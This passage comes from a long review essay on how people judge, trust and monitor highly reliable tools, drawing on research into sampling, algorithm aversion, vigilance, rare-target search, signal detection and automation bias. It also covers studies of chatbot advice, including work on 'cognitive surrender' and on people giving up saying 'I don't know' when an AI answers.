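Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that sampling error accounts for almost the whole effect. When they reanalysed the original data by applying prospect theory to the frequencies each student had actually seen, most choices agreed with the theory. In a replication with 46 students, people's estimates of the probabilities also closely matched the frequencies they had seen (median correlation 0.97). On this account, people weigh their evidence in the usual way but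 have too little of it.

A much larger analysis found that unrepresentative samples only partly explain why people choose differently after reading the odds than after sampling outcomes. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The choices differed by 10 to 13 percentage points on average, depending on the measure, and by about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky. People typically drew 20 samples, and in 36 percent of trials they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. But even in trials where the observed frequencies were close to the true odds, a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data.

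Researchers don't agree on the cause of this remainder. One possible cause is that people give more weight to what they saw last, but only 10 of 21 studies found this, and two found the reverse. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues report in *The reversed description-experience gap* that the gap reverses after controlling for biased samples. The type of problem may explain part of the conflict. Wulff and colleagues found little or no gap on one of their measures for choices between two risky options, and many of those choices came from Glöckner's study.

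If a tool fails once in 1,000 uses, 98 percent of users will have seen no failure after 20 uses, so small samples are enough to make the risk feel like zero. Reading the failure rate beforehand may not help for long. In experiments where people choose between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they tend to take the sure loss at first but come to prefer the gamble within five rounds of feedback.

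These findings all come from a rather artificial task. Olschewski and colleagues (2023), in *The future of decisions from experience*, note that most studies have people choose repeatedly between two options and show them numbers as feedback. Users of a real tool often get no feedback, and they remember an unnoticed error as a success.

### What one failure does to trust

About 5 percent of people who use a 99.9 percent accurate tool 50 times will see an error. The error rate they observe will be at least 2 percent, which is twenty times the true rate of 0.1 percent. Everyone else will observe a rate of zero, so nobody can observe the true rate in only 50 uses.

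Trust falls sharply after such a failure. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and the students could check the readings before accepting its diagnosis. The aid correctly diagnosed about 71 to 95 percent of the faults, depending on the group. When its early diagnoses were all correct, students' trust rose, then fell slightly below its starting level after the first wrong one. Students who saw a wrong diagnosis at the start needed about 20 correct ones to regain their initial trust.

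Even after that, students who had seen an early failure went on checking, looking at 97 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 percent for students who had not. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 2 of the 44 students who had seen an earlier failure accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The numbers are small, but losing trust in the aid seems to have helped these students, which is one argument for showing people failures in training.

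*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a robot that delivers building materials. Average trust was 65 before people had worked with the robot, 77 after a successful delivery and 57 after a failed one. An apology from the robot raised it to 66. Higher trust would hardly be justified, since the robot had failed in one of its two deliveries.

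Under Bayes' rule, one failure of a reliable tool should change a user's judgement more than one success. Suppose a user wants to know whether a tool is 99.9 or 99 percent accurate. A correct result is almost equally likely either way, so it raises the odds of the higher figure by less than 1 percent. An error is ten times as likely if the tool is 99 percent accurate. It therefore takes about 255 correct results to offset one error. If the choice is between 95 and 75 percent, which is closer to the spacecraft experiment, seven are enough.

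A user who thinks a tool is equally likely to be correct 99.9 or 99 percent of the time, and sees the first error on the twentieth use, should be 89 percent sure that the true figure is 99 percent. A first error after 1,000 correct results should cause little concern. If large independent tests had already made the odds 100 to 1 in favour of 99.9 percent, a first error on the twentieth use would only reduce them to about 12 to 1.

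These calculations assume that errors are independent. If a program always fails on the same kind of case, one failure is a good reason to distrust it on cases of that kind but only a weak reason to distrust it elsewhere.

### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, with 2,367 participants, of when people abandon a tool for something worse rather than just trust it less. In three of the studies, participants predicted business students' success as a percentile of their class. In the other two, they predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts, some made their own, some did both, and some did neither. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own.

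The model did better than people in every study. For airline passengers, people's forecasts were off by almost twice as much as the model's. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. The 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83 percent of them saw it do better. Seeing a human's errors did not significantly reduce the number of people who bet on the human.

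This model was far less than 99.9 percent accurate. About 18 percent of its forecasts for the students were within 5 percentiles of the correct value, and it got 12 percent of the airline ranks exactly right. Participants had expected it to be far more accurate. In the first study, those who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would be within 5 percentiles 47 percent of the time. Those who had watched only the model guessed 28 percent, which was much closer to its actual accuracy.

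The loss of confidence in the model was therefore a correction, but people who had watched only the model had seen its mistakes and not their own, and they overestimated themselves. They thought their own forecasts would be within 5 percentiles 33 percent of the time, when the true figure for humans was about 14 percent. This can't fully explain why people avoided the model, because those who had seen both sets of mistakes avoided it too.

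Another reason may be that people expect a person to improve. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. Control also matters, since Dietvorst and his co-authors found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

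In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that blatant mistakes, which a layperson can spot, put people off an adviser more than equally large mistakes that are harder to see. This held whether the adviser was a statistical model or a large language model. Participants avoided people who made blatant mistakes much as they avoided algorithms that did. A direct replication of an influential earlier study suggested that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion found in that study too. This could be a problem for language models, because some of their remaining errors are on questions that people find easy.

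Other researchers have looked for algorithm aversion and not found it. Schultze, in *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, designed a preregistered experiment to make the aversion as likely as possible to appear, but participants relied more on the algorithm's advice than on a person's. They were only taking advice, whereas participants in the 2015 studies had to leave the whole decision to either the algorithm or a person. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had people judge answers to economic questions labelled as coming from a human economist or a chatbot, and found no preference for the humans. That experiment tested general attitudes to algorithms, so it has little bearing on what happens after a failure.

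A meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants found that people's preference for AI depends on whether they think it is more capable and whether they want personal treatment (summarised in MIT Sloan, 2025). People should therefore start out very well disposed towards a tool with a reputation for 99.9 percent accuracy at an impersonal task.

It is unclear whether a tool that is correct 99.9 percent of the time would keep people's goodwill after an error. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test an algorithm many times more accurate than the human, but they presumed that people would keep using one if its advantage were large enough. Their example of a popular algorithm was Nate Silver's 2012 election forecast, which was right about all 50 states, so people had no mistake to react to.

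Suppose a person who is wrong in 5 percent of cases sees a tool make an error on the twentieth use and stops using it. They are probably right to doubt that it is 99.9 percent accurate. But if it is 99 percent accurate, they will make five times as many errors as the tool would have, so stopping is an overreaction unless the tool's errors are much more serious than their own. For example, a bookkeeper who occasionally mistypes an invoice can reasonably abandon a program that has just paid the same invoice a thousand times.

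## Why people miss things they seldom see

Someone who checks the output of a tool that is correct 99.9 percent of the time is looking for an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases. Psychologists have studied such tasks since the Second World War, when radar operators tended to miss signals near the end of their watch. They distinguish the vigilance decrement, in which people detect a smaller share of targets the longer they watch, from the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

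The tasks also differ. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in vigilance experiments comes and goes, whereas radiologists and baggage screeners study an image that stays on the screen until they move on. Supervising a self-driving car is mostly a vigilance task, while checking a machine translation is more like reading an X-ray.

### Time on watch

Norman Mackworth reproduced the radar operators' problem in experiments he published in 1948. Participants watched a blank clock face for two hours as a single hand moved round it in small equal steps, and had to report the occasional larger jump. Detection fell by 10 to 15 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the remaining 90 minutes. Later researchers found that the decline usually becomes significant within 15 minutes, in experienced people as well as beginners. It mainly affects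 weak signals, so an operator who misses a small dim blip at the end of a watch would probably still notice a large flashing one.

Early theories blamed boredom, holding that monotony lowers arousal and a drowsy brain misses signals. Some evidence supports this. In 1965 Jane Mackworth gave half of 56 participants a strong amphetamine and the other half a placebo, and the drug greatly reduced the decline. But low arousal can't explain why people find watching tiring and stressful, as *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out.

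According to a rival account, watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the brain can restore it. If so, performance should decline more steeply on harder tasks, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites several studies that found this. In experiments described in *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, performance also fell more when people had to hold both spatial and verbal information in mind than when they held only one kind.

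A third possibility is that attention drifts to other thoughts rather than running out. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tests a compromise called resource-control theory, in which the supply of attention stays constant but the ability to keep it on the task weakens. The paper found that vigilance and control declined together, which fits the theory but doesn't rule out a common cause such as fatigue. The debate remains open, and it matters in practice because watchers need more to do if they are bored but less if they are exhausted.

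### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a hand tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects, a rough imitation of luggage under X-ray. Participants could look for as long as they liked. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when 1 in 10 did, and 30 percent when 1 in 100 did. Errors by a program that is correct 99 percent of the time would be as rare as the tools in that last condition.

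Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in specialists at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the ordinary workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. They added the cases slowly enough that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3 to about 1 percent. One of 14 radiologists read each case, and none reported noticing that a case didn't belong. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

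The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20 percent of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers, who expected to find cancer, found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

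Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the setting changed along with the prevalence, which weakens the comparison. They could hardly have raised the share of cancers in a working clinic to 50 percent without the staff noticing. They argue that readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real, and so should have missed fewer cancers there. But a false alarm in the laboratory would not have led to a healthy woman being called back for more tests, and that alone could have made the readers quicker to flag a case.

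Few experiments have used targets as rare as 1 in 1,000. The closest evidence comes from a mobile-phone game in which players inspect luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of these searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. These frequencies are for individual kinds of item, so a player who rarely sees one kind may still find others often. The result therefore applies more to an unusual kind of error than to a tool that hardly ever errs. Medical screening has the same problem, because some signs of cancer are much rarer than cancer itself.

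### How much evidence an alarm needs

Missing rare things is partly reasonable. Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in 1966, explains why and gives a way to calculate when people are missing too many.

Suppose a person checking a tool's output forms an impression of how suspicious each case looks. Errors look more suspicious than correct cases on average, but some correct cases look more suspicious than some errors. The checker chooses a level of suspicion, called the criterion, and flags everything above it. With a lower criterion, the checker catches more errors but also flags more correct cases.

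The distance between the average error and the average correct case, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It describes how well the checker can tell the two apart, whatever the criterion. Psychologists often call it sensitivity, which is confusing, because the sensitivity of a medical test does change with the criterion. If both kinds of case follow a bell curve of the same width, researchers can calculate d′ from the results:

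d′ = z(share of errors flagged) − z(share of correct cases flagged)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each outcome is worth. The checker should flag a case if

P(error, given the evidence) × (value of a catch + cost of a miss) > P(no error, given the evidence) × (value of a correct clearance + cost of a false alarm)

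By Bayes' rule, the evidence multiplies the odds of an error by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the output is wrong than if it is right. Rearranging gives the smallest likelihood ratio that justifies an alarm:

optimal criterion = [P(no error) / P(error)] × [(value of a correct clearance + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a catch + cost of a miss)]

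If the payoffs are equal, the second bracket is 1 and the threshold for raising an alarm depends only on how rare errors are. With one error per 1,000 cases, the checker should raise an alarm only when the evidence favours an error by at least 999 to 1. The table shows the results for an ideal checker with a d′ of 3, who is good at telling errors from correct output.

| Share of cases with an error | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Likelihood ratio needed | Errors missed | Correct cases flagged |
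|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | equal | 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | equal | 9 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | equal | 99 | 51% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | equal | 999 | 79% | 0.007% |
| 0.1% | 100 times | about 10 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 999 times | 1 | 7% | 7% |

(The last two rows count only the costs of mistakes and give no extra value to correct decisions.)

In a million outputs with 1,000 errors, the ideal checker with equal payoffs catches about 210 errors and raises about 70 false alarms. With the criterion that suits a 50 percent error rate, the checker would catch about 930 errors but raise nearly 67,000 false alarms. That many false alarms would be absurd when checking a newsletter for spelling mistakes. Evans and colleagues make the same point with flying saucers, arguing that a person who thinks they have seen one should usually conclude that they haven't.

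Many checking jobs exist because a miss is much worse than a second look, and this changes how readily a checker should flag errors. If a missed error is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal checker catches about 770 of the 1,000 errors and accepts some 12,000 false alarms. Someone who still demands odds of 999 to 1 is making a serious mistake, even though their eyesight and knowledge haven't changed.

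*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets, measured by d′, did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in criterion, so the average may be too high. The analysis included fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the others lacked the necessary data. Most of the rare-target conditions had a prevalence of 2 to 5 percent.

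The mammography results fit this pattern only loosely. They imply a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, as well as a stricter criterion in the clinic. With only 50 cancers, the drop in d′ could easily be due to chance.

### Hasty key presses

People's criterion can look stricter in the data even when their judgement has not become stricter. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), suspected that many participants saw the target but pressed the "absent" key before they could stop themselves. They had 20 young adults search for hand tools among other objects and let half of them correct their previous answer by pressing another key.

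| Images with a target | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed | False alarms, no corrections allowed | False alarms, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 0.70% | 0.80% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.00% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 0.06% | 0.03% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that participants who missed rare targets had noticed them but responded too fast. Participants who could correct themselves caught most of the extra misses, and people slowed down after missing a rare target, although nobody had told them they were wrong. Without corrections, the results look like a shift in criterion, since d′ is about 3.7 for both the most common and the rarest targets.

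This is a good objection to the first experiments, but it doesn't explain the whole effect. Even with corrections, the miss rate rose from 4 to 10 percent. The rise was not statistically significant, but with ten people in the group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real one. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) report that in later studies, many of them with harder images, self-correction reduced misses but did not remove the effect. Newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when the targets were rare (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013, *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*).

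Haste of this kind is also an unlikely explanation for the missed cancers, because radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while Fleck and Mitroff's participants averaged less than three seconds per image. Fleck and Mitroff instead concluded from this difference that rarity probably doesn't cause many misses in radiology. They cited a 2003 study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately readers detected disease. But Gur's measure of accuracy covers all possible criteria for reporting disease, so it wouldn't change if readers merely became more reluctant to report something. When Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that suggests such a shift.

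Not every study finds the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013), even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones. The paper suggests that its task may have been too easy, because participants made few errors of any kind.

### Stopping too soon

People also spend less time looking when they expect to find nothing. Wolfe and colleagues proposed in 2005 that people searching for rare targets give up in less time than it takes, on average, to find one. A quick "nothing there" is nearly always right, so stopping early seems to work.

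In *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) modelled search with two thresholds, one for deciding whether an object looks enough like a target and another for deciding when to stop searching. When they gradually raised and lowered the prevalence of targets over 1,000 trials, the first threshold and the time people took to answer "absent" both changed with it, while people's ability to tell targets from other objects (d′) stayed the same. In another experiment, where 98 percent of the bags contained a target, people made more false alarms and became very slow to say that a bag was clear.

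Eye-tracking supports the idea that some searches end too early. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, radiologists' eyes never rest on the area around more than a third of the cancers they miss. In many other cases, they look at the right place but don't recognise what is there. Making people slow down may not help much. In a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and his co-authors, participants received "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, but their miss rates stayed relatively high. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) disputes that early stopping is the cause when the objects on the screen are moving.

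### Feedback and wandering thoughts

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect of rarity on people who check a tool at work. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted by about one standard deviation more when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, participants mostly learn that there was nothing to find. In daily work, a checker may not hear about a missed error for months, if ever.

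Without feedback, people can even shift in the opposite direction. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, participants looking for threatening faces began to label more of the ambiguous ones as threatening when real threats became rarer. In search tasks, withholding feedback has tended to weaken or remove the usual shift toward missing rare targets, but not to reverse it. In Fleck and Mitroff's study, which gave no feedback, participants who couldn't correct themselves still missed 31 percent of the rare targets.

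A new study suggests that the low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement may be more closely related than their separate literatures imply. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for some participants and 50 percent for others. After a quarter of the displays, the program prompted participants to report whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

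People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and there was some evidence that their minds wandered more when targets were rare. In most of the analyses, mind wandering alone explained the misses about as well as mind wandering and target prevalence together. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some direct effect, because the differences between their statistical models were small and two decades of earlier findings would otherwise be hard to explain.

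The evidence that mind wandering causes people to miss targets is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers controlled how rare the targets were, but not when people's minds wandered, and a person who is tired or uninterested may both daydream and miss things. The questions may also have brought people's attention back to the task, in which case the study underestimates how much their minds would otherwise have wandered. At 10 percent prevalence, a target came up about once in ten displays. Someone checking a tool that is correct 99.9 percent of the time would go an average of 1,000 cases between errors, which leaves far more time to think about something else.

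## How monitoring declines when a system is reliable

In the search experiments, people looked for the targets themselves. When people supervise a machine that does the looking, they can also miss things because they expect the machine to catch them. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1990s, first with simulated cockpits and control rooms and more recently with AI chatbots. Most of the systems they used failed far more often than once in 1,000 cases.

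### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its risk of failure warrants. Automation bias means following an automated aid over contrary evidence, or overlooking something because the aid did not flag it. This bias leads to errors of omission and commission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) defines the first as failing to act because the automation gave no alert, and the second as acting on guidance that is wrong. A pilot who overlooks a failing engine because no warning light came on makes an error of omission, while one who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning makes an error of commission.

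Automation bias and complacency overlap. Someone who accepts a wrong diagnosis without looking at the readings shows automation bias, because they followed bad advice, and complacency, because they didn't check it. Some researchers separate the two by the type of failure. For Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, for example, wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice reveals complacency.

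Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency and automation bias both depend on where people direct their attention. On their account, people with several tasks neglect the one the machine seems to be handling. Many therefore never weigh the evidence, whereas other researchers had attributed automation bias to a fault in how people weigh it. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, complacency should be worst when other tasks compete for a person's attention.

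A missed failure does not prove complacency by itself, since even a supervisor who checks as often as the risk warrants will miss some.

### Constant reliability and single failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency impairs performance. Forty people used a PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5 or 56.25 percent, while for the others its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

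After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people whose automation alternated in reliability. This does not show that better automation makes people worse monitors, because the constant group included participants whose automation missed nearly half of the malfunctions. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently and the automation's reliability made no difference, as the attention account predicts.

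In this experiment, "reliability" means sensitivity, the share of malfunctions that the automation catches. Sensitivity can differ greatly from accuracy, the share of all checks that are correct. Suppose a program checks a gauge once a second for ten minutes and misses 2 of 16 faults, each lasting one second. Its sensitivity is 87.5 percent, but if it raises no false alarms, it is right in 598 of 600 checks, an accuracy of 99.7 percent.

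Malfunctions were common in that simulator, but a real cockpit system may run for months without one. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore had people watch for a single failure in each 30-minute session. A tool that is correct 99.9 percent of the time would fail about once every 30 minutes if it handled a case every 1.8 seconds.

People often missed the failure when they had other tasks to do at the same time, but monitored the same complex display well when it was their only job, which agrees with the 1993 experiment. They also did poorly at a simple watching task. The attention account explains this less easily, because nothing competed with that task. The result looks more like the vigilance decrement, or the mind-wandering in the study by Dewis and colleagues. Perhaps people monitor badly both when they have too much to do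 and when they have too little. If so, the boredom and exhaustion theories of watching are less opposed than they seem.

A single failure can also be a false alert. In a simulation of fetal heart monitoring, no participant in the single-error condition rejected the incorrect alert, according to *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*.

### Comparing levels of reliability

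Nathan Bailey tested whether monitoring gets worse as reliability rises, which is a separate question from whether it suffers when reliability is constant. He ran two experiments for a doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004). Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while they monitored automated displays for failures. The second experiment included only one automation failure in three sessions. Bailey and Scerbo published the results in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (2007).

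They found that trust rose and monitoring got worse as the system became more reliable, and that levels of reliability they considered realistic severely impaired detection. More complex displays also made monitoring worse. People who monitored highly reliable systems kept getting worse as they gained experience. Bailey also found that participants who reported trusting automation more, and using it more often, monitored less well. This is a correlation, and people who dislike monitoring may be more willing to trust a machine.

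Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, found that reliability hardly affected how well people detected failures. Their 96 participants monitored several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 percent. Eye-tracking showed that participants divided their attention about equally among the displays throughout, although the least reliable display erred six times as often as the most reliable.

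The conflict may come from the experiment's design. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people who watch several displays tend to form one level of trust for the whole system. Such a person will treat the 95 percent display like the others, but might still check less if every display were 95 percent reliable. In that case, the experiment would show that people don't adjust their checking to each display's reliability, but not whether they check less when the whole system is more reliable. The experiment also covered only reliabilities from 70 to 95 percent, so it provides little evidence about 99.9 percent.

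Foroughi and colleagues found that participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm gives a supervisor something to look at and reject, while a miss leaves the display looking normal. Participants also detected fewer of the automation's failures when they were busier.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera to support the idea that higher accuracy increases automation bias. The review reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied between high and low. But this is the 1993 contrast again, in which the constant aid was both steadier and more accurate on average, so the comparison can't show which property caused the extra errors. Bailey and Scerbo's experiments are better evidence that the level of accuracy itself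 matters.

### Noticing that a tool has got worse

A tool's reliability can also fall without warning, for instance when the cases it handles change. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how large the fall must be before people report it. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches using an automated aid that was at first correct 75 or 90 percent of the time. After at least 60 training screens, the aid's accuracy stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked each of its outputs over another 100 screens and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable.

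The researchers used these reports to estimate the drop at which half of participants would press the button. After 20 screens, it was 18 points for the aid that started at 75 percent and 16 points for the one that started at 90. People noticed smaller drops as they saw more screens, and the two aids differed reliably from 80 screens onward. After 100 screens, the estimated drop was 2.5 points for the 75 percent aid and 4.6 points for the 90 percent aid.

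Tan and colleagues suggest that users of the better aid dismissed its early errors as chance. The statistical model in the paper supports a more favourable reading than complacency. When the aid had not got worse, a typical user of the 75 percent accurate aid had a 31 percent chance of reporting a failure within 100 screens, compared with 9 percent for the 90 percent accurate aid. When accuracy had dropped by 10 points, the chances were 91 percent for the 75 percent aid and 94 percent for the 90 percent aid. So users of the better aid raised far fewer false alarms and caught a large drop at least as often. The drop was easier for them to notice in one respect, because losing 10 points doubles the errors of a 90 percent aid but increases those of a 75 percent aid by only 40 percent.

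The participants looked at every output, which few people do with a tool that hardly ever fails. Even someone who looks at every output will find it hard to notice a fall in accuracy from 99.9 to 99 percent, because there is still a 37 percent chance that the next 100 cases contain no error.

### Accepting a wrong diagnosis

To find out why people follow bad advice, researchers need to know what those people looked at before accepting it. Reichenbach and colleagues tracked this in a simulated spacecraft, where the readings that would confirm or contradict the aid's diagnosis stay hidden until the user clicks on them. Each reading then appears for ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough to verify most diagnoses, so the researchers can count how many of the necessary ones each person opened.

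Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, review earlier experiments with this simulator in which 21 to 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of these participants had not opened all the readings needed to check it. As in Reichenbach's study, participants checked less if they had never seen the aid fail.

Only a minority of those who had checked everything accepted the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues distinguish two other explanations for these mistakes. A person may notice that the readings contradict the aid but decide to trust the aid anyway, or may open the readings without taking them in, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". The second possibility is a problem for any organisation that makes employees confirm that they have reviewed the evidence, because a click shows only that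 the evidence was on the screen.

The experiments also tested whether people check less when the degree of automation is higher, meaning that the machine does more of the task, from gathering information to acting. Manzey and colleagues gave some of their 56 engineering students an aid that only diagnosed faults. Others had an aid that also recommended what to do, or one that carried out the repair after the student approved it, and a control group worked by hand. All the aids improved performance when they were right. The most automated aid left students less able to manage when they had to work by hand again, but complacency and automation bias were about the same with all three aids.

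Earlier results conflict. In a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots dealt with ice on a simulated aircraft. Those with an aid that identified where the ice was performed better than unaided pilots when the aid was correct and worse when it was wrong, even though they could feel the error through the controls. When the aid also recommended a response, its errors harmed performance more. Rovira and colleagues (2007) found the same pattern in military command decisions. Lorenz and colleagues (2002), however, found that people spent more time checking an aid that would act on its own unless they vetoed it. That aid gave them a fixed interval in which to object, so they may have checked more because they had the time. Manzey's experiment, with 56 students in four groups, was too small to resolve the conflict.

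### Cognitive surrender

Unlike a cockpit aid, a chatbot takes questions on any subject and answers in fluent prose, with reasons. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a chatbot's answer with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

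In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone and another 238 could consult OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, so that about half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with a short explanation.

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93 percent of the time if it was right and 80 percent if it was wrong. People working alone solved 46 percent of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71 percent when its answer was right and 32 percent when it was wrong. Those with access were also more confident overall, at 77 points out of 100 compared with 65 for people working alone, and those who had been given more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

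The figure of 80 percent overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones intuition suggests, and people working alone got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who gave the chatbot's answer would have made the same mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy from 46 to 32 percent is a fairer measure of the harm. That fall is still substantial, and it persisted in two later experiments, one that added time pressure and one that added payment and feedback for each puzzle. People who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow wrong answers, and people who did well on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to.

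Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation. Shaw and Nave place these results in a theory that adds AI as a third system. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their view that AI now influences decisions as much as the other two. The answers people gave to seven puzzles can't establish that. They also don't show that people stopped thinking, since some may have worked on the puzzle, disagreed with the chatbot and decided that its answer was more likely to be right. The clicks in the spacecraft simulator are more direct evidence of what people did before they accepted an answer.

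A chatbot that is wrong half of the time makes errors about 500 times as often as a tool that is correct 99.9 percent of the time. If people relied on a better chatbot in exactly the same way, they would solve more puzzles with it than alone once it was right about 36 percent of the time, though they would probably rely on it more. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy.

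### Giving up "I don't know"

Someone who is unsure can also decline to answer, an option that Shaw and Nave did not measure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

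In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36 percent of the questions when they had no AI and 6 percent when they could ask it. When the experiment was repeated with recorded AI answers, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The last three experiments also varied whether participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining.

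| Experiment | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| The same, with money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, no money at stake (repeat) | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| The same, with a reminder of the stakes at each question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
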